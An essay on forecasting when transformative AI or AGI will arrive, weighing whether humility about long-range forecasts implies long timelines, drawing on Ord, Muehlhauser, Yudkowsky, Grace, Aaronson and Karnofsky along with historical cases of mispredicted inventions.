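# Why humility about long-range forecasting does not by itself imply long AI timelines

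## What AI timelines are and what the forecasting record is said to show

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some important milestone. The milestone that matters most for planning is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A related milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though almost every forecaster defines it a little differently. Forecast dates range from 2027 to the second half of this century.

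Many people distrust all of these dates because forecasts about technology ten or more years ahead have a poor reputation. They often conclude that transformative AI is probably a long way off. Whether that follows depends on what a timeline claims and on what anyone knows about the accuracy of such forecasts.

### How to read a timeline

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over all the years in which an AI milestone might arrive, rather than naming a single year. This is her timeline distribution. Its median is the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. Its 80% interval runs from the year by which she gives arrival a 10% chance to the year by which she gives it a 90% chance, leaving a 20% chance that the true date falls outside. The early and late tails are the probabilities she gives to arrival much sooner or much later than the median. People with "short timelines"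 have a median within about ten years, and people with "long timelines" have one several decades away or more.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or from 2029 to 2126 if counted from 2026. He puts a 10% chance on arrival by 2029, about 20% on the next five years, and 10% on arrival after 2126. The interval extends 9 years before his median and 88 years after it.

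Nearly all timeline distributions have a peak fairly soon and a long late tail. One trivial reason is that AI can't arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives another reason in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. AI companies have been making progress by using fast-growing amounts of computing power, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is probably close to the most the US economy could sustain. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, that growth slows and the chance of arrival in any given year starts to fall.

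The median alone doesn't show the shape of a forecast. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His distribution at the time for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" peaked in 2028, but he put only 27% on arrival by the end of that year. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. A minister told "four years" would take that to mean three to five. On Ord's paraphrase, Kokotajlo meant something closer to "it could be next year, or it could be six presidential terms from now".

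Two people with quite different medians can still agree about a great deal. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of reaching some AI milestone within one year, 50% within five and 90% within twenty-five, while another gives 10% within four years, 50% within twenty and 90% within a hundred. Their medians differ by a factor of four. But if both distributions are log-normal (a bell curve when the years are plotted on a logarithmic scale), they share about 58% of their probability, and the second forecaster still gives about a 13% chance of reaching the milestone within five years, the first forecaster's median. Similarly, Ord reproduces the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and they have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, with a lot of overlap.

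Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured the same thing across a panel of experts and a wide range of questions about AI. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts, so about half would remain even if the experts all agreed.

### Until what, exactly?

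In a 2016 report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, Luke Muehlhauser showed that definitions of advanced AI can vary in many ways. He defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that matches the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, with at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone who cares mainly about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and human cost. Someone who worries about losing control of AI might consider only a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and require 90th-percentile performance at any price. All of these are sensible things to forecast, and there is no reason to expect them in the same year.

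Question wording alone can shift the forecast date by more than half a century. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, and in September 2026 it published answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which is within their careers. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which most of them won't live to see. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large.

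Some people think that AGI is already here. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, with AGI defined as a system that handles a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that such a system exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The survey was small, but Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which also argued that the frontier systems of the day should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but agrees that the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see from the foot of a mountain. From below, "inside the cloud" is clear enough to plan around, but once the mist starts to thicken, nobody can say at which step they entered it. This difficulty is a reason to date transformative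 AI by its effects on the world.

### The dates on offer in late 2026

The forecasts below come from five sources. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its latest results on AGI. The AI Futures Project, the small research team behind *AI 2027*, published its newest numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, some 1,800 people have answered the standing question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The other two sources are the AI Impacts survey and Ord himself.

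| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
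| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | A single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other tests | September 2032 |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
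| Ord, via Forethought, 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, not 50%, and the experts' conditional 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20%. These figures are rough because medians across a panel don't combine exactly. The question was also when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

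The AI Futures Project's dates have changed a lot in a short time. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. That autumn METR, which evaluates frontier AI, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, so they had been too confident that progress would be slower. But a date brought forward mainly because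 of one piece of evidence could also be pushed back, and they say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

Others who have looked at the same evidence are less sure. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the fast forecasts outright. Many of those forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

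The forecasts behind the Metaculus median also vary widely. When 1,741 people had answered the question, the median was July 2032, with half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. In March 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median was September 2032. Another forecasting site, Manifold, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which includes the same adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine over text, images and audio. The forecast for an easier milestone, in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has been April 2028.

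People who run AI laboratories mostly give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away; Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares this with his December 2025 estimate of "five to 10 years". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train the system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. His colleague Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reasonably asks how anyone will score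 that prediction in a year's time.

### What studies of long-range forecasts found

A long-range forecast usually means one about something at least ten years ahead, though EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no agreed definition. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate such forecasts have been. He found that most existing arguments relied on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing embarrassing ones. He located a handful of systematic evaluations (Albright in 2002, Parente and Anderson-Parente in 2011, Fye and colleagues in 2013, Kott and Perconti in 2018) and paid for a further one by Mullins, but could not learn much from any of them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971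 and 1991, and the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone who was right half the time was perfectly calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. There was also usually no simple baseline for comparison, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy.

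The best-designed study that Muehlhauser knew of was by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years out. But when Tetlock published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones. The often-repeated finding that accuracy falls towards chance rests mostly on forecasts three to five years ahead, on subjects like elections and defence budgets, and Muehlhauser thought the drop was smaller than people often claim. His 2016 report also cites a review by Mullins, the most exhaustive he had seen, which suggested that extrapolating measured trends usually beats expert judgement. Holden Karnofsky titled a 2022 essay on the subject "The track record of futurists seems … fine". On AI in particular, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters of the past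 18 months expected too little progress. Overall, the long-range record is more accurately described as mostly ungraded than as poor.

### Two conclusions that people draw

People tend to confuse two conclusions drawn from the forecasting record. The first is that AI is far away, which moves the median date later. The second is that nobody should be confident about when AI will arrive, which calls for widening, or spreading a distribution over more years because one trusts one's model less. An ungraded record supports widening fairly directly. It supports a later date only with a further premise about the direction of the errors, such as that forecasters have usually predicted dates that were too early, or that AI belongs to a reference class (a set of past cases taken as comparable) in which things nearly always took longer than people said.

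Muehlhauser had already encountered the first inference in 2016, in the form "AI was over-hyped before, so today's projections are too optimistic". After reading through the history of the field, he ended up closer to the second. He wrote that we know "very little" about timelines and gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years. Despite this wide uncertainty, he confidently predicted in the same report that there would be no high-level machine intelligence within ten years, though he admitted that this judgement rested partly on gut feeling.

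People who expect advanced AI soon can make the same mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030", but a forecasting record that is mostly ungraded doesn't support that much confidence. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert forecast, finds none of them especially reliable and concludes that they neither rule in nor rule out AGI soon.

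There are four main views about what this implies for AI timelines. One is that doubting a forecast can raise the probability we give to early arrival as well as late arrival. Another is that we should presume AI is distant until someone shows that it is near. Some defenders of short timelines answer that a claim about the next few years isn't a long-range forecast, so the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead is barely relevant to it. A fourth view is that no probability of arrival, early or late, is reliable enough to base policy on.

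## The argument that uncertainty runs in both directions

Someone who says "nobody can predict technology, so AI must be fifty years off" has just made a prediction about technology. People who hold that uncertainty runs in both directions start from this observation. In steps, their argument goes:

1. Nobody can time the arrival of transformative AI with much accuracy.
2. "Not for fifty years" is a claim about when it will arrive, just as "within five years" is.
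3. If people are bad at timing an event, that is a reason to be less confident in any claim about its timing, whether the claim puts the event early or late.
4. So a poor forecasting record undercuts "not for fifty years" as much as it undercuts "within five years".

Few people in the debate deny that it is hard to predict when advanced AI will arrive. The claim that it won't arrive for fifty years is also a forecast, which is easy to miss because it sounds like a refusal to make one. Someone who is 90% sure of that claim assigns only a 10% chance to arrival in the next five decades, or an average of 0.2 percentage points a year. This person is confident about what AI researchers will fail to do in the 2040s, 2050s and 2060s.

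The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that the doubt applies equally to early and late dates. That claim would fail if past forecasters had nearly always named dates that were too early. It would also fail if "not yet" were a safe default that takes no forecasting skill, like predicting that a particular volcano won't erupt next Tuesday.

The argument shows only that "it's a long way off" doesn't follow from "we can't forecast this". That inference closely resembles what the blogger Scott Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. The argument doesn't show that AI is near, or that arrival within five years is as likely as arrival after fifty. Evidence about AI itself, such as an ability that current systems lack, could still support a late date.

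### Muehlhauser's two limits

Luke Muehlhauser put numbers on this position in a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. He began with a 2009 conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky thought people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades. Aaronson agreed that nothing in physics ruled this out, but "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him.

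Muehlhauser found no way to settle when AI would arrive. Most surveys of experts had drawn on conference audiences full of enthusiasts, and research on expertise suggested that people predict poorly when they have had no feedback on similar predictions. Computing power followed a fairly steady trend, but nobody knew how much of it AI would need, or whether the software would be ready. He listed eight developments that could change the pace. Four would slow progress: an end to Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and a decision not to build such machines. Four would speed it up: a breakthrough in neuroscience, human enhancement, quantum computing, and a "Sputnik moment" that sets off a race. He didn't know which of the eight would happen, or in what order.

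His conclusion was that nobody could reasonably be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. If T is the number of years until AI arrives, then:

P(T < 30) < 0.7 and P(T > 100) < 0.7

So everyone should have put at least 30% on arrival after 2043 and at least 30% on arrival before 2113. Muehlhauser thought this constrained his probabilities "quite a lot". It rules out confidence that AI will arrive before 2043 or after 2113, but the median could still fall almost anywhere. A person who gave 65% to the next ten years would meet both conditions if the other 35% lay beyond 2043, and so would a person who gave 65% to the centuries after 2113.

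The figures of 30, 100 and 70% were judgement calls, and Muehlhauser admitted that he hadn't spelled out the reasoning behind them. They also reflect what people knew in 2013. If the 30-year limit still applied today, it would rule out Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution, which gives about a 90% chance that AI will match top human experts within 25 years. Whether the limit should still apply depends on how much we have learned about AI in the last thirteen years, which we can't determine from humility about forecasting.

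### Why "I don't see how to do it" is weak evidence

Yudkowsky gave a different argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thought confident claims that AGI is distant mostly came from a feeling of not knowing how to build it, and that experts feel much the same way two years before an invention as fifty years before it. If so, the feeling is almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

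Suppose an inventor thinks her invention is equally likely to be two years away or fifty years away. Suppose also that 95% of inventors in either position would say they don't see how to do it. When she notices that she doesn't see how to do it either, her probabilities should stay at 50% each.

Yudkowsky also argued that the best-informed people in a field determine when an invention arrives, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge. An AI researcher outside the leading project may be missing an idea that someone inside it already has, so how hard the problem seems to her is weak evidence of how close the leaders are. Even the leaders tend to judge difficulty by today's tools. In 2017, Yudkowsky guessed that one computer-science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

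Yudkowsky told a story about a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which the machine has to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later the best score jumped, though not as far as 80%. His point was that anyone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should find the two-year question easy.

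This is a fair test of whether the panelists based their claim on a model of AI progress. It doesn't show that the claim was wrong, because some long-run forecasts rest on averages, which a person can know without knowing the details. For example, a doctor may be unable to name an illness that a healthy patient will certainly avoid this year and still be right that the patient will probably live for decades.

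### Where the Wright, Fermi and Rutherford stories come from

Yudkowsky relied largely on historical examples to argue that experts can't tell when an invention is near. He reported that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He also compared the AI researchers' complaints about difficulty to Ernest Rutherford's 1933 remark that energy from the atom was "moonshine". All three stories have some basis but are somewhat simplified.

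The Wright remark is a recollection from seven years later. Aviation Quotations traces it to a speech that Wright gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France and modesty would have been well received. The version in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* has a different ending and no source. The same page includes a letter from May 1900 in which Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", so he had been more hopeful a year before the prediction. In Paris he concluded that he should give up prediction altogether, not that inventions come sooner than people think.

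The Wrights' story better supports the point about leaders and outsiders. They flew in 1903 but made their first official public flights only in 1908. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird*, Orville recalled that "scarcely anyone believed in it until he had actually seen it". So for up to five years, much of the public thought that what the Wrights had already done was impossible.

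The Fermi story comes from his colleague Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard (1968) writes in *Reminiscences* that early in 1939 he sent the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When they asked what he meant, he said there was a "remote possibility" and put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it may kill you. The 90% is therefore an inference from the 10%, and the only account is by Szilard, who disagreed with Fermi.

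More importantly, Fermi was guessing whether splitting uranium atoms released spare neutrons, not estimating a date. A chain reaction needs those neutrons to split other atoms, and a physicist recalls on Web of Stories that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether there were any. Fermi could soon check his guess. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia University, and Fermi's own experiment found them too. He and Szilard then worked together on how to build a reactor.

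*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the companion website to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves most of this out. It goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" and asks where Fermi could possibly have got his 10%. It fairly points out that people can always find a plausible argument against something that later turns out to be true. But Fermi was giving a low probability on a question that an afternoon's work could settle, which isn't much like being convinced that AGI is decades away. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he hadn't kept the citation for the further claim that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off.

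Szilard's behaviour is a better example than Fermi's, because he had believed in the idea of a chain reaction longer than anyone and still came to see it as hopeless shortly before it worked. After five years of looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, he gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* records that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the splitting of uranium that same month. By 26 January, Szilard had telegraphed London to cancel the withdrawal.

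Rutherford's view was more reasonable than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Yudkowsky described him as dismissing energy from fission, but fission was discovered five years after he spoke. Backreaction (2011) quotes the report in *Nature* of 16 September 1933, which contains a warning against looking for power in "atomic transmutations", and explains that Rutherford was talking about nuclear reactions set off by a beam of protons. Those reactions were in fact hopeless as a way to generate power. Rutherford did think that the atom held useful energy. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people would release it before they had learned to live in peace.

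Rutherford also had some hype to correct. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* reproduces a newspaper report that his laboratory's splitting of the atom might multiply the world's electrical power by 160. Rutherford, the best-informed person, was more sceptical than the outsiders who thought the breakthrough had come, so deferring to the people who know most doesn't always favour an early date. Still, the method he had in mind wasn't the one that worked. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, writes that Szilard took Rutherford's word "moonshine" as a personal challenge, and nine years later Fermi had a working reactor.

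*Scientific American* published another such prediction in 1940, in an article about nuclear chain reactions called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which Anders Sandberg discusses in his post *Don't Worry*. French physicists had started a chain reaction in uranium under water and watched it die out, because the neutrons moved too fast to split enough atoms. The article reported that most scientists thought this would very likely hold in general. But engineers can slow neutrons down or use a different material, and they soon did both. Sandberg argues that even good evidence that something fails under known conditions is a poor guide to what happens once people deliberately change those conditions. He sees the same mistake in claims that AI will stay safe because it is still unreliable.

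### Whether the examples are fair

The people in these stories are famous because the invention came soon afterwards. Nobody quotes those who said in 1850 that powered flight was fifty years away, because they were right. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also called flight decades away when it *was* decades away, and wrote that his point was only that this feels the same as when an invention is close.

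That answers part of the objection. One good case is enough to prove that even a leading expert can feel far from an invention that is two years off. But the strength of that feeling as evidence depends on how often it occurs, which we can't learn from a handful of selected cases. Suppose the inventor began by giving a 50% chance to being two years from success and a 50% chance to being fifty years away. If only 5% of people who are two years away say that they don't see how to do it, against 95% of people who are fifty years away, her own failure to see how should cut the chance that she is close from 50% to 5%. If half of the people who are close would say it, the chance falls to about 34%. It stays at 50% only if the feeling is equally common in both groups. Yudkowsky claimed that key inventions "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, but his examples don't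 establish how often this happens.

Muehlhauser's post includes some evidence that nobody chose for its outcome, or at least not as blatantly. In 1973, Donald Michie asked AI and computing experts when computers would show "intelligence at adult human level". Their most common answer was more than fifty years. The fifty years ended in 2023 and that answer was right, but it was easy to get right because it covered every later date.

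The entrants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship did less well. They were asked when a program would beat the human world champion, and one of the 43 named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen named earlier years, 28 named later ones (11 of them 2010 or after), and one said never. Two-thirds underestimated how quickly programs would improve, even though programs had been improving at a regular pace for twenty years and simple extrapolation gave almost exactly the right answer.

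The mathematician David Hilbert made predictions that were wrong in both directions. In the early 1920s, he reportedly told an audience that they would all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of 2 is transcendental. The transcendence proof came within a few years and the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

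On this evidence, people who call a technology distant are sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong. Confidence in a distant date therefore looks rash when it rests on a feeling that the problem is hard. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger rule of thumb that we should read an expert forecast of fifty years as five.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, agreed "forcefully" with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. Grace (2021) disagreed with the other half, including his account of how people come to recognise a danger.

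The title of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but in five of the eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works by letting everyone know that it's no longer embarrassing to leave. He predicted that no such signal would ever come for AGI, and that people would remain about as unsure as they were in 2017 until very near the end.

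Grace doubted that fire alarms do this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stays put even when an alarm goes off. She also pointed out that scientists became worried about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA without any single decisive event. A few people raised the problem, others looked into it, and the concern grew. She expected the same with AI, and was confused by Yudkowsky's view that things would look much the same until AGI arrived. She advised people to keep reading the evidence while correcting for the reluctance to look frightened, and not to assume that we will always miss a real signal.

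If Grace is right, the arrival of AGI is hard to predict now but may become easier to predict as it gets closer. The absence of warning signs would then be some evidence that AGI isn't imminent, and the argument that uncertainty runs both ways would weaken as AGI approached. The first controlled chain reaction fits her view, at least for insiders. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* includes a recollection that by the morning of 2 December 1942 Fermi knew exactly when the reaction in his reactor would become self-sustaining. But outsiders knew nothing about it, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

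The record of AI forecasts since 2017 partly supports each of them. Opinion has shifted a long way as evidence came in. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. Ord also cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "long timelines" used to mean no AGI for at least thirty years, and now often means ten or twenty. But people still disagree about what the evidence means, as Yudkowsky predicted.

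### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord argues that when well-informed people still disagree after years of looking at the same evidence, each of them should spread their probability widely. To keep a narrow range, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of the others sees the matter more clearly than you do, but he points out that among equals the other person does about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence. Many of them already have wide distributions. Epoch AI collected a set of leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

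He suggests that simply averaging the distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable approach. The two imaginary forecasters from the previous section illustrate the effect. One gave an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and the other gave it a 50% chance of arriving within twenty. If they trust each other equally and average their distributions, the shared median is ten years. The first forecaster becomes less confident that AI is near, lowering the chance of arrival within five years from 50% to 32%. The second becomes less confident that it is far, raising that chance from 13% to 32%. Their 80% intervals had run from 1 to 25 years and from 4 to 100 years, and the new one runs from about 1.6 to 64 years.

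It is hard to decide who counts as an equal. Including Aaronson's "few thousand years" in the average in 2009 would have stretched the late tail enormously, while including only the staff of AI companies removes most of it. Ord would include a broad range of experts, which seems sensible, but it is a choice, and people tend to find their own side better informed. Experts also read each other's work, so ten similar forecasts may amount to only two or three independent opinions. Some of the disagreement comes from forecasters predicting dates for different milestones, rather than from different expectations about the future.

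### Whether it binds people who expect AI soon

The argument rules out confidence in an early date as well as a late one. Muehlhauser accepted this from the start, since the first of his two limits applies to people who are sure that AI is near. Ord also accepts it, rejecting both short and long timelines in favour of what he calls broad ones. He worries that some people working on AI risk have gone from preparing for the possibility of early arrival to making plans that depend on it.

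Yudkowsky's position is less clear. He wrote that most claims that AGI is far away "(or that it's near)" had no model behind them, that he wasn't claiming AGI was imminent, and that people can rarely time such things more than a year or two ahead. Read literally, this counts against a confident forecast of AGI in 2030 as much as against one of 2080. But nearly all of his examples are of people who expected too little, and he spent the essay urging readers to start work at once, so it is easy to conclude that AGI must be close. In his later dialogue on the subject, a character called Humbali insists that anyone with doubts should forecast later dates.

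A forecaster can accept the argument and still have an early median, as long as they leave a real chance of late arrival, as Kokotajlo's distribution does. Dario Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" leaves hardly any such chance, so he would need evidence about AI strong enough to outweigh the general difficulty of timing inventions. A sceptic who is almost certain that AGI won't come before 2075 needs equally strong evidence.

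## The argument that AI should be presumed distant until shown otherwise

Many sceptics think we should presume that an unprecedented event won't happen this decade, so the burden of proof falls on those who predict it will. Almost every decade in history has passed without a new technology transforming civilisation, so the chance for any particular decade starts out very low. Raising it much takes evidence that we would be far more likely to see if transformative AI were close than if it weren't. On this view, expert hunches and impressive demonstrations don't qualify, because researchers had both in earlier decades when they wrongly predicted that AI was close. The sceptics conclude that the estimate for the next ten years should stay low.

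The arithmetic behind this is fine. Suppose a sceptic gives transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is twice as likely if AI is near raises this only to 2%. Evidence ten times as likely raises it to 9%, and to reach 50% she would need evidence 99 times as likely. This is why people say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But the same tenfold evidence would bring someone who started at 10% to 53%, so the argument depends heavily on how the sceptic arrived at 1%.

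The history of computing offers the sceptic some support. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, could do. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, came about a century later. Someone who had said every ten years from 1843 that such a computer was more than a decade away would have been right ten times in a row, then missed its invention the eleventh time.

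### Aaronson's "few thousand years"

Scott Aaronson took a version of this view in his 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, transcribed in *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*. He thought AI had made little progress in fifty years. In the 1960s, researchers had famously considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate, but they turned out to be competing with a billion years of evolution. He knew that people he respected expected AI within decades, but he would stay at "a few thousand years" until somebody gave him a compelling reason to move towards their view.

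Slow progress alone doesn't justify an estimate of thousands of years, which also requires some measure of how much work is left. If fifty years of research had done 1% of the work, the rest would take 4,950 years at the same pace, but if it had done 10%, the rest would take only 450. Aaronson had no such measure, and Yudkowsky suggested that "5,000 years" expressed how hard the problem felt. Aaronson answered, "I think that's basically correct." He had named a number partly as a game, and meant that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so it could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

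That range leaves almost no probability for the next few decades, even though it sounds humble. A reader quoted on Overcoming Bias' *Aaronson on Singularity* complained at the time that Aaronson had offered "centuries or even millenia" without any justification. Aaronson did expect some warning, since he thought we would see AI at the level of an ant, then a frog, and so on, long before it overtook people. Yudkowsky thought it had already passed the ant. Presuming that AI is distant is much less risky if clear signs will appear in time to change one's mind.

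In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, when he saw the empirical case for generative AI, and he then took a two-year position at OpenAI. He still defends part of what he said in 2009. Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a key idea, but most of the progress came from making neural networks bigger, which hardly anyone foresaw. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that would have let him predict it. But he thinks he was wrong to place the burden of proof "only on those saying a dramatic change would happen". He had thought he was radically uncertain, but in practice he was guessing that things would stay much the same.

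### Karnofsky's answer

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked how heavy the burden of proof should be. He started from the reaction that the whole idea is "too wild", which he had shared. He suggested that people who react this way usually have in mind a simple view on which the claim looks very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, for example, we think of the huge number of startups that weren't. Karnofsky looked for the equivalent views of AI and tested his own forecasts against them. He gave AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

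People have tried and failed to build this kind of AI for decades, which is one argument for presuming it distant, but the record is too short to be strong evidence. Suppose the field began in 1956 and has gone seven decades without success. If the chance of success had been 10% in each decade, seven failures in a row would still happen 48% of the time. If it had been 1%, they would happen 93% of the time. The failures therefore favour the 1% figure over the 10% figure by only about two to one.

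Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy estimate that gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, based on little more than the length and scale of the effort to build it so far. Whether this is a neutral starting point is disputed. To get from 20% to Karnofsky's estimate of two-thirds, anyone who accepts it needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI arrives this century as if it does not. That is a substantial requirement, but much less than the 99-fold evidence that the sceptic with the 1% estimate wanted.

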